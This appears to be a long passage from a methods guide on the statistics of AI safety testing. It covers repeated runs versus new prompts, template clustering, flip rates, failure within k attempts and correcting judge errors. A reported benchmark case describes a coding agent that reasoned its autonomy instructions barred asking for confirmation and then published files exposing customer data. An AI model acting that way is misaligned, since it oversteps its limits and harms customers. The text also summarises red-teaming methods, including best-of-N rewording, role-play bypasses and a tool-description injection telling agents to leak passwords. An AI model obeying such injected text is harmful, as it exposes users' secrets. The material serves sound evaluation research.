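So far, new prompts have cost nothing. In practice somebody has to write and check them, and a test scenario with simulated tools and files can take far longer to build than to run. Zhou and colleagues give the number of runs per prompt that makes the best use of a fixed budget:

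K = √[(within/between) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of a run)]

If a new prompt costs as much as 20 runs, the best K in the safety example is √(1.25 × 20) = 5. A budget worth 1,000 runs then pays for either 40 prompts run five times each, with a standard error of 3.5 points, or 47 prompts run once each, with a standard error of 4.4 points. On the LeetCode problems, where the variance within problems is small compared to the variance between them, repeating problems becomes a better use of the budget once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs.

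### When repeats are necessary

Repeating the same prompt is the right choice when the verdict is about that prompt alone. For example, a developer who has just fixed a particular dangerous reply can't find out whether the model still gives it by testing 500 other prompts. Variation between prompts doesn't matter here, and the exact bounds for independent trials apply to runs of that one prompt, so showing a failure rate below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. The same reasoning applies to a fixed list of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that someone who cares only about a specific set of questions needs to measure only the noise between runs.

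A broad test with few runs per prompt is a poor guide to any single prompt in it. Larsen estimates that a single run gives about 7.5% of harmful prompts a different label from the majority label over 20 runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each prompt three times at temperature zero in one phase, and for several models a large majority of prompts showed no failures. This suggests a low average failure rate for those models, but three clean runs on an individual prompt are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

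Testers also need repeats to measure the two variances separately, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how many items a benchmark needs, used three runs per prompt. Two runs are enough for a rough estimate, because the within-prompt variance is half the share of prompts on which the runs disagree. If a tester runs 100 prompts twice, the runs disagree on 10 of them, and the overall failure rate is 10%, then the within-prompt variance is about 0.05, the total variance is 0.09, and the between-prompt variance is about 0.04.

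For any K of two or more, let fᵢ be the share of runs that failed on prompt i. The estimates are

within = average of [K/(K − 1)] × fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)

between = variance of the fᵢ − within/K

Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem. This gives only a rough estimate of the factor 1 + within/between. When they tried it on half of their problems, the estimate differed from the value on the other half by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, which is large relative to the median factor of 1.34. The estimate should still be good enough to show whether more repeats are worthwhile.

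The choice is less obvious when comparing two models. If both get the same prompts, the tester can take the difference on each prompt, which cancels much of the variation between prompts because the same prompts tend to be hard for both models. Run-to-run noise doesn't cancel, so it makes up more of the remaining variation. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Using 1,980 different questions once each would reduce it to 4.2, so new questions are still better if the tester can get them.

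Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, saw this noise in a safety test. They gave 200 harmful prompts to a small open model and to a version they had retrained for safety, collecting one reply per prompt at temperature zero. The retrained version's unsafe rate was 3 points higher than the original's. When they repeated the test on both models, its rate was 5.5 points lower.

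Latif and colleagues then collected eight replies per prompt at temperature 0.6. The retrained version's unsafe rate was 0.2 points lower, with a 95% interval from 1.9 points lower to 1.6 points higher. They detected no effect, although either of the first two tests could easily have been mistaken for evidence of one. To calculate the interval, they resampled whole prompts with all their replies, so that eight replies to one prompt didn't count as eight prompts.

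### Prompts from the same template

The advantage of new prompts depends on how independent they are of each other. Test writers often paraphrase a small number of templates or put different requests into the same role-play story. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so the second version provides less information than an independent prompt would.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For groups of m prompts each, it is

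design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 if results from prompts in the same group are no more alike than results from any others, and 1 if prompts in the same group always give the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would provide as much information.

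In Kaur's example, groups of 25 prompts with a ρ of only 0.1 produce a design effect of 3.4. At that design effect, 300 prompts written from 12 templates, 25 from each, give about as much information as 88 independent prompts.

Suppose the model passes all 300 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.0%. Putting 88 into the same formula gives 3.3%, but Kaur warns that this is only a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. With ρ = 0.1, that model gives a bound of 2.0%. In the extreme case where all versions of a template pass or fail together, the 300 prompts amount to only 12 trials, and the bound is 22%.

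The same formula applies to repeated runs, with each prompt as a group. In the safety example, ρ is 0.04/0.09 = 0.44, so ten runs per prompt have a design effect of 5, and 500 runs give as much information as 100 independent trials. Repeated runs of a single prompt can never give more information than 1/ρ independent trials, or 2.25 in this example.

Scoring the same reply repeatedly has a similar limit. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), scoring each reply from the AILuminate safety benchmark with three judge models and three scoring prompts cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five scoring prompts and eight repeats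 of every rating cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

A tester who already has results can correct for groups without estimating ρ. The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for evaluations with related questions, adds up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over groups (Σ over prompts in the group (sᵢ − s̄))²]

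Here sᵢ is the score on prompt i and s̄ is the average score. If the scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Miller calculated this standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and it was about three times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

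### Planning by the number of sources

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether a tester can predict the loss before running the evaluation. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which has many versions of each school maths problem. Qiu drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates, recorded how much one model's score varied from draw to draw, and checked how often an ordinary 95% interval, which treats the problems as independent, contained the model's score on the full pool:

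| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the full-pool score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 version each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 versions each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 versions each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 versions each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intervals were about equally wide in every row, so a reader could not have told from the reported results that the last row was much less reliable.

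Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, using templates made from 15 problems not used in the check. At that value, 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. With ten templates, doubling the number of versions of each from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The simple design effect predicts that drawing from ten templates makes the score 2.77 times as variable as drawing from 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. It was higher because the 100-template draws used a large share of the available templates, which made their scores unusually stable. Correcting the formula for this gives 3.49. For the ten-template sets, widening the ordinary intervals by a factor of 2.77 raised the share containing the full-pool score to 93%. Intervals made by resampling whole templates from the 100 problems contained it only 85% of the time, because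 ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ.

Problems from the same source aren't always so alike. Qiu's second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and ρ was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects still gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Planning for this loss of information required no new testing, because public results from as few as three earlier systems predicted it quite well for a typical new system. Safety testers could plan the same way if they kept earlier models' results for each prompt and recorded which template each prompt came from.

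The choice of groups also matters. On a third maths benchmark, Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty, and the formula again seemed to show a large loss. The loss disappeared once every draw contained the same mix of subjects and difficulties. By the same logic, if a safety test always includes the same number of prompts from each category of harm, the categories shouldn't be treated as random groups. Templates within a category still count as groups if another version of the test would use different templates.

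### What carries over to safety

Zhou et al. and Qiu measured how well models solve problems. Their formulas work for any test with a pass-or-fail score, but their numbers may not apply to other tests. Qiu notes that ρ is specific to each pair of model and benchmark, and Zhou et al. limit their results to one benchmark at one temperature. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), run-to-run variation accounted for 11% to 34% of the total variance. On the LeetCode problems, it accounted for 5% to 41% of the variance within a single model's results, depending on the model.

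Repeating prompts probably helps more in safety testing than it did on the LeetCode problems. Commercial models often run at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.3, which makes their replies vary more. Many harmful prompts also seem to draw mixed results over repeated runs, as in Nguyen and colleagues' test of Llama 2. Even so, new prompts are at least as good as repeats for estimating an average failure rate, whatever the variances are. The tester has to run a pilot to measure how much better they are in a particular safety test.

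The loss from templates could be as large as on GSM-Symbolic or as small as on SWE-bench Verified. A role-play story that gets past a model's training may work for many different requests, which would make ρ for the stories high. If the model responds mainly to the request inside the story, ρ for the stories will be low, and the tester should worry about reusing requests rather than stories.

Prompts from one benchmark also have a lot in common, and adding more of them doesn't show how the model would do on another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models on four safety benchmarks, each with four versions of the software around the model. About 59% of the random variance came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and badly on another. The study estimated the reliability of an overall safety ranking at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and projected 0.51 for a test with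 12 benchmarks and eight versions of the software. With only five models, the interval around the 0.25 estimate ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether such a ranking is reliable.

### The Claude 2 figures

Testers who repeat their prompts need to publish results that distinguish prompts from runs. Kaur discusses the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and reported that in four cases it gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

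The card doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate of harmful responses, which is the rate users experience. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. If it flagged prompts by their average score, some of the other 324 may also have produced harmful responses, and the true rate could be higher. According to the card, one of the flagged prompts succeeded in about half of its samples, so its success was neither a fluke nor certain on every attempt.

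Under the first reading, 1.2% is the share of prompts that produce a failure within five attempts, which is useful for judging the risk from people who keep trying. A count of harmful responses for each prompt would have given both rates and the two variances needed to plan the next test.

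## What happens when the same prompt is run many times

Failure counts for each prompt exist for four small open models, though the Claude 2 card doesn't give them. Larsen ran 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. The requests kept their plain wording, with nothing added to get around a model's safety training. An AI judge labelled all 70,080 replies as refusals, partial answers or full answers.

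### How often the label changes

The flip rate is the share of prompts that don't get the same label on every run:

| Model | Temperature 0 (5 runs) | 0.3 (5 runs) | 0.7 (5 runs) | 1.0 (5 runs) | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
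| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The average flip rate over 20 runs is 24.9%. Many of these flips are between a refusal and a partial answer, which may not matter to a tester who only wants to know whether a reply was safe. When Larsen reduces the three labels to two, the average flip rate falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as unsafe and to 11.4% if they count as safe.

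Flip rates also rise with the number of runs. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping within five runs and a 64% chance within 20. The last column of the table is higher partly because it covers more runs, and a flip rate is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

More flips don't necessarily mean more failures. Full answers were rarest at temperature 1.0, where they made up 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that replies at that setting may be too incoherent to help anyone, which would make the model look safer without making it more cautious.

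Copyright requests were by far the least stable. On 89% of the 112 copyright prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed on a label, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen attributes this to models having no clear line on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. The percentages are rough, because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and the category figures imply more unstable prompts than the overall results allow, unless some prompts fall into two categories. Still, results from a test made up mostly of copyright requests will probably be much harder to reproduce than results from one about self-harm.

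### Why labels change at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, results flipped between runs for 5% to 12% of prompts. The likely cause is the rounding problem that Horace He demonstrated with 1,000 identical requests.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds along the way. If it keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but each score in a language model is the result of a very large number of additions. When the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer are nearly tied, the order of those additions can still change which one scores higher.

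Larsen sent the prompts in batches of 32, without the settings that force a fixed order of calculation. At temperature zero, Llama gave identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. Most of the differences didn't affect the label. Qwen's text varied on 722 prompts, but its label changed on only 81.

In at least 9 of those 81 flips, the model gave five identical replies and the judge labeled them differently. The judge ran at its default temperature, so its labels were partly random. The rates at temperature zero therefore mix changes in the model's replies with changes in the scoring. For Llama, the judge labeled identical replies differently on only one prompt out of 643. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models.

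### What three runs per prompt can show

Larsen's abstract advises one run per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at high temperatures and ten when the runs come from several temperatures. The paper's conclusion is simpler and recommends at least three runs per prompt. Both are based on Llama's replies. For each prompt, Larsen drew a few of the runs at random, took their most common label, and checked whether it matched the most common label in the full set:

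| Runs drawn | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |
| 10 | | | | | 97.8% |
| 20 | | | | | 100% |

Every 100% in the table compares the full set of runs with itself, so perfect agreement is guaranteed. According to Larsen, agreement above 97% at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 takes all five runs. But the data can't show whether five runs are enough, because there is no larger set at those temperatures to compare them with.

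The smaller samples have a milder form of the same problem, because the runs being checked helped determine the correct label. If a prompt fails exactly half the time, a single run drawn from a set of 20 will match the set's majority 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a fresh run.

The overlap has a larger effect on a result that Gautam, Schwall and colleagues report in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026). Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses one AI model to play the user in a conversation with the model under test and another to grade the transcript. They ran eight Norwegian safety scenarios ten times on each model and scored every run from 0 to 100. For models with their safety training intact, the score from one run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points. With nine runs, the gap was 0.9 points. They conclude that ten runs bring the score to within about one point.

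The 0.9 figure follows from the 8.3 figure, whatever the models did. Leaving one run out of ten moves the average by exactly one-ninth of the distance between that run and the ten-run average, and 8.3 divided by 9 is about 0.9. It is more useful to compare the results with the score the model would get over a very large number of runs. Assuming the runs are independent, a single run typically differs from that score by about 8.7 points, after correcting for each run being part of the average it was compared with. Dividing by √10 gives a typical error of 2.8 points for the average of ten runs.

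Ten runs can still be enough for a particular comparison. Gautam and colleagues compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 scenarios. For the larger Borealis models, the standard deviation between runs was 4 to 5 points, so a ten-run average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Borealis scored 6 to 14 points higher at three of the four model sizes, which is more than chance would easily produce. At the smallest size the gap was only 0.8 points, which they treat as within the noise.

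A bigger problem with the three-run advice is that Larsen treats the majority label as the truth. Suppose a model refuses a request 80% of the time and answers it in full 20% of the time. The majority over 20 runs will almost certainly be "refuses". Three runs will give the same majority 90% of the time and ten runs 97% of the time, so by this measure more runs improve the test, even though they make it more likely to call the prompt safe. If 1,000 people send that request, about 200 will get the harmful answer.

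The tester would do better to look for any failure. Three runs have a 49% chance of showing at least one failure on this prompt, and it takes 14 runs to reach 95%.

The high agreement rates also come mostly from prompts that get the same label every time. In the data behind the table, 68% of Llama's prompts got the same label in all 20 runs (73% with the judge used for the flip rates), so a sample of any size is right about them. All the errors fall on the other 32%, where a single run gets the majority label wrong 23% of the time and three runs get it wrong 15% of the time.

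Three runs and 299 trials can both be reasonable advice because they serve different purposes. Three runs per prompt give a fair guess at the model's most common response to each one. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. That rate can apply to one prompt or to a whole category of prompts, depending on what the tester sampled.

A three-run test of 876 prompts contains 2,628 trials, plenty for estimating the average failure rate on that list, but three runs are a weak test of any single prompt. If five of the prompts fail 20% of the time and the rest never fail, the test will almost certainly show at least one failure, but on average it will miss about half of the five.

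### Whether short tests make models look too safe

Broadwater (2026) argues in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that tests with three or fewer runs per prompt systematically underestimate how often models fail. This paper and an earlier one, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, describe a short and a long test of the same four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, with five from each of 18 risk categories. The short test ran each prompt three times at temperature zero. The long one ran each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

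Whether a short test underestimates the risk depends on what the tester reports. If the tester reports the share of runs that fail, the result is correct on average for any number of runs. For a prompt that fails 10% of the time, the average over many tests will be 10% whether each test has three runs or 100, but the three-run results will vary much more.

The share of prompts with no failures, by contrast, can only stay level or fall as runs are added. The same prompt has a 73% chance of producing no failures in three runs and almost no chance of doing so in 100. In the short test, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the long test, which was inevitable unless nearly every prompt either always failed or never did.

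The two papers' results for Gemma and GPT-OSS are harder to explain. In the short test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989, so they seemed nearly tied. But in the long test at temperature zero, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS failed 7.8%.

Part of the change comes from the scoring. The short test gives half credit to a reply that isn't harmful but doesn't clearly refuse, while the long test counts it as a failure. On the short test's scale, the long-test results would be 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS, still 10 and 6 points below the short-test scores. Chance probably doesn't explain these gaps, because with 270 independent runs on the same prompts, the short test should normally land within about 3 points of the long-run score.

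Other figures for the short test don't match either. Broadwater reports a failure share of about 7% or more for every model, but a score of 0.989 is possible only if at most 2.2% of replies failed. Something other than the number of runs probably differed between the two tests. The papers are therefore weak evidence of how much a three-run average misses, though arithmetic alone shows that longer tests are better for individual prompts.

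The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. Incoherent text accounted for 6.1 percentage points of GPT-OSS's 7.8% failure rate. If only harmful replies count, Gemma's failure rate was 5.4% and GPT-OSS's was 1.3%, which raises the ratio from about 2.5 to about 4.

Broadwater found that estimates for most prompts settled after 20 to 50 runs. This range is a useful guide for prompts that fail fairly often, but an estimate can also settle at zero because failures are too rare to show up. After 50 runs without a failure, the upper bound on a prompt's failure rate is still 5.8%, and after 100 it is 3.0%.

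At temperature zero, even these bounds may be too optimistic. The replies vary because of conditions on the server, which runs sent close together may share. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* acknowledges that correlated runs would make the true uncertainty larger than calculated. Spreading the runs over several days would probably reduce the correlation.

Raising the temperature had no consistent effect. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates stayed roughly level. So although greedy decoding (temperature zero) can hide failures, it doesn't always make a model look safer.

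For short prompts and cheap models, cost is a poor reason to stop at three runs. At the prices in the study, testing 225 prompts on one model, including judging the responses, costs about $0.06 with three runs per prompt and $0.95 with 50.

### Repeated runs of coding agents

Coding agents are language models that edit files, run commands and use online services. Each task takes many steps, so two runs can diverge at many points. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 212 software tasks that each contained a safety risk, such as an instruction in a tool description to send passwords to an outside server. It tested each model with four or five harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and ran each combination four times on every task.

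A program checked whether the harm happened, for instance by looking for a fake password in the server's log. No AI judge scored the runs, so an inconsistent judge can't explain the differences between them. Each task had a harmless version, and a result counted only if the agent completed that version in all four of its runs. This keeps an agent that can't do the work from being counted as safe.

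The table shows how often harm occurred at least once within one, two or four runs, for four of the models and for all 11 together. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Within one run | Within two | Within four | Tasks with mixed results over four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 16.6% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.1% | 22.4% | 25.4% | 12% |
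| Qwen3.7-Max | 59.0% | 67.1% | 73.8% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.9% | 64.1% | 67.4% | 15% |
| All 11 models | 46.0% | 51.0% | 55.0% | 18% |

Each model's overall rate was very stable over the four repetitions, with a standard deviation between 0.4 and about 1.2 percentage points. But two runs of the same task with the same agent disagreed about 10% of the time. Two teams that each ran the benchmark once would probably report almost the same overall rate but disagree on which tasks were dangerous.

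In one task, the user asked for a change that would let anyone download internal support files without logging in. Kimi-K3, running in the Codex harness, wrote in its reasoning that this would expose customer data, and considered pausing. It then concluded that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation, and it published the files. In another run with the same harness, it wrote that those instructions were about finishing tasks rather than bypassing safety judgement, and it stopped.

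The number of runs can also change a ranking. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max are almost level after one run, with GPT-5.5 slightly worse. After four runs, Qwen3.7-Max is worse by more than six points, because its failures are spread over more tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the two models' eligible tasks and harnesses weren't identical. But rankings can change in this way between any two models whose failures are spread differently.

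Feng and colleagues use the four-run figure for their headline results. The 20.9% they report for Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness is the share of tasks on which at least one of four runs caused harm, so it shouldn't be compared with a single-run rate from another benchmark. A task that shows no harm in four runs isn't necessarily safe, since the upper bound on its failure rate is 53%.

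### Failure within k attempts

The four-run figure is an example of failure within k attempts, which for one request with failure rate p is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ if the tries are independent. For a set of m requests with different rates, the tester has to calculate this for each request and then take the average:

failure within k = (1/m) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Putting the average failure rate into the single-request formula gives a different answer, and often a much higher one. All three models below fail on 1% of single attempts:

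| How the failures are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 10% of requests fail 10% of the time | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 1% of requests always fail | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Someone who keeps trying will get a harmful reply to almost any request from the model in the top row. The model in the bottom row gives a harmful reply every time to a few requests and never to the others, however often they are repeated. If the average failure rate is 1% per attempt, the average chance of getting at least one harmful reply to a request in 100 attempts must be between 1% (the bottom row) and 63.4% (the top row), however the failures are spread across requests.

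A test that runs each prompt once can't distinguish these models, however many prompts it includes. It also can't show whether a developer should look for specific requests that the model handles badly. Fixing those would help the bottom model, but the top model's failures aren't tied to specific requests.

The coding agents were closer to the bottom row. If every task had a 46% chance of harm on each run, the agents would have caused harm at least once in four runs on 92% of tasks. The actual figure was 55%, because on most tasks an agent caused harm in either all four runs or none.

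Larsen also estimated how many tries it would take to get a full answer. The median was two tries among the 454 pairings of a prompt and a model (13% of the total) that produced at least one full answer in 20 runs. This leaves out many pairings that rarely fail, because a pairing with a 1% failure rate has an 82% chance of producing no full answers in 20 runs. The median would be much higher if it covered every pairing that can fail.

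If the tester has at least k runs of each request, no model of the failure rates is needed. With c failures in n runs, the estimate for that request is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

As in the exact binomial bound, C counts combinations, so the fraction is the share of groups of k runs that contain no failures. For a request with one failure in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain no failures, so the estimated chance of at least one failure in two attempts is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the formula for a known rate gives 44%. Estimates made this way are too low on average because the observed rate is uncertain.

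### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testers often can't make as many attempts as a determined person with an automated script can. If they measure each request's failure rate over 100 attempts and use it to calculate the chance of a failure within 1,000, the result will be too low, because the calculation treats every request that hasn't failed yet as one that never will. A request with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure, but it will almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000.

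*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how failure rates are distributed across all the requests, including those with no failures yet. It assumes that the rates follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. It uses the values of α and β that make the observed failure counts most likely.

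Only α is needed for the prediction. If Fₙ is the share of requests that have failed within n attempts, the predicted share for a larger number N is

F_N ≈ 1 − (1 − Fₙ) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 70% of requests have failed at least once within 100 attempts, so 30% have not. If α is 0.4, going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the remaining share by (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 0.40. That leaves 12% of requests without a failure, so the predicted share that have failed is 88%. If α is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.79 and the predicted share is 76%. A low α means many requests have failure rates very close to zero, so extra attempts add failures slowly.

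The test covered 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of two models, three automated ways of varying the wording and two AI judges. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the share of requests on which the model would fail within 1,000 attempts. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the shortcut. In one combination for GPT-4.1-mini, the measured share was 75.2%, the method predicted 74.3% and the shortcut predicted 63.4%.

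The predictions were too low in 9 of the 12 combinations. The largest error was also an underestimate, with a prediction of 82.5% against a measured 88.6%. A tester who uses the method to set a safety limit should therefore add a margin.

Smaller tests also gave useful predictions. With 50 attempts per request instead of 100, the average error in predicting the result for 1,000 attempts was 2.3 percentage points. Using only 40 of the 159 requests raised it to 2.9 points. In one combination, ten attempts per request predicted the 50-attempt share of 93.3% to within 0.3 points, while the shortcut was off by almost 23 points.

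All of these results come from models that failed often. In every combination, at least 72% of requests failed within 1,000 attempts. The experiment doesn't show whether the method works for a model that almost never fails, where the estimate of α would depend on a handful of requests. The parameters were also fitted using one set of requests, one way of varying them and one judge, and changing any of these can change the prediction.

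If no request fails in 100 attempts, the method has nothing to fit, but the tester can still calculate an upper bound. With 159 requests, 15,900 trials without a failure limit the average failure rate on those requests to 0.019% with 95% confidence. For a given average rate, the expected share of requests that fail within k attempts is highest when every request has the same rate, so the formula for a single request gives the worst case. At 0.019%, an average of at most 17% of the requests would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts each.

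## How scoring errors change the verdict

Every failure count depends on a judge, the person or model that scores each response as safe or unsafe, and judges make mistakes. Some mistakes are random, so the same response can get different labels on different days, which looks like run-to-run variance in the model under test. A judge can also mislabel a certain kind of response every time. These consistent mistakes cause no variance, and running more trials doesn't remove them.

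Suppose a model gives the same safe refusal every time, so its true failure rate is zero, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. If the judge does this at random, about a third of the prompts will get mixed labels over 20 runs. If it flags the same 2% of prompts every time, none will get mixed labels. The measured failure rate is 2% in both cases.

Larsen measured some of the random scoring error. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the two replies different labels in 0.44% of word-for-word identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Scoring each reply several times and taking the majority label would remove much of this noise, but it would not correct mistakes the judge makes consistently.

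### How a 1% failure rate becomes 2.9%

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. In 10,000 trials, the model fails 100 times and the judge catches 90 of those failures. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 safe responses. The total is 288 flags, a measured failure rate of 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the flags are false, even though the judge scores about 98% of responses correctly.

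If the limit is 2%, this model is well within it. But after 10,000 trials, the 95% lower bound on the flagged share is about 2.6%, so a tester who trusts the judge will confidently but wrongly call the model non-robust, and more trials will increase that confidence.

Scoring errors affect tests that allow no failures even more. With this judge, a model that never fails has a 30% chance of completing 59 trials without being flagged, and a 0.2% chance of completing 299 without being flagged.

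Missed failures can make a model look more robust than it is. If a judge never raises a false alarm but misses half of all failures, 299 trials without a flag show only that the failure rate is below 2%, not 1%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 598 trials without a flag, and the tester has to know the miss rate to calculate that number.

### Correcting the reported rate

Let t be the share of failures that the judge catches, w the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, and p the true failure rate. The share of responses it flags is then

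r = t × p + w × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (r − w) / (t − w)

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01, the true 1%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. The formula needs a judge that flags failures at a higher rate than it flags safe responses. The result becomes unstable when t − w is small, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

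Testers don't know t and w exactly. They have to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both humans and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes this uncertainty. In the notation used here, with n trials and a calibration set of a safe and b unsafe responses, it is

Var = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × w(1 − w)/a + p² × t(1 − t)/b] / (t − w)²

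The first term shrinks as the tester runs more trials. The other two shrink only with more human labels. For the example with 10,000 trials, the formula gives these intervals, cut off at zero and without the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add:

| Calibration set | Standard error | 95% interval for the true 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's error rates known exactly | 0.19 points | 0.6% to 1.4% |
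| 10,000 safe, 100 unsafe | 0.25 points | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| 1,000 safe, 100 unsafe | 0.53 points | 0% to 2.0% |
| 100 safe, 100 unsafe | 1.59 points | 0% to 4.1% |

With 100 safe responses in the calibration set, the standard error is about eight times as large as it would be if the tester knew the judge's error rates. Nearly all the increase comes from uncertainty about w, because safe responses are so common that a small change in w adds or removes many flags. The tester in this example should label about 15 safe responses for every unsafe one, according to the allocation rule that Lee and colleagues derive.

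The human labels might be more useful without the judge. If humans label 1,000 randomly chosen responses and the tester ignores the judge, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for the corrected judge with 1,100 labels. At a failure rate of 1%, the corrected judge would have the smaller error only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.7% of safe responses. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none of the seven judges they tried improved on human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did improve on them. A judge is most likely to help when the true rate is near 50%, far from the rates that matter most in safety testing.

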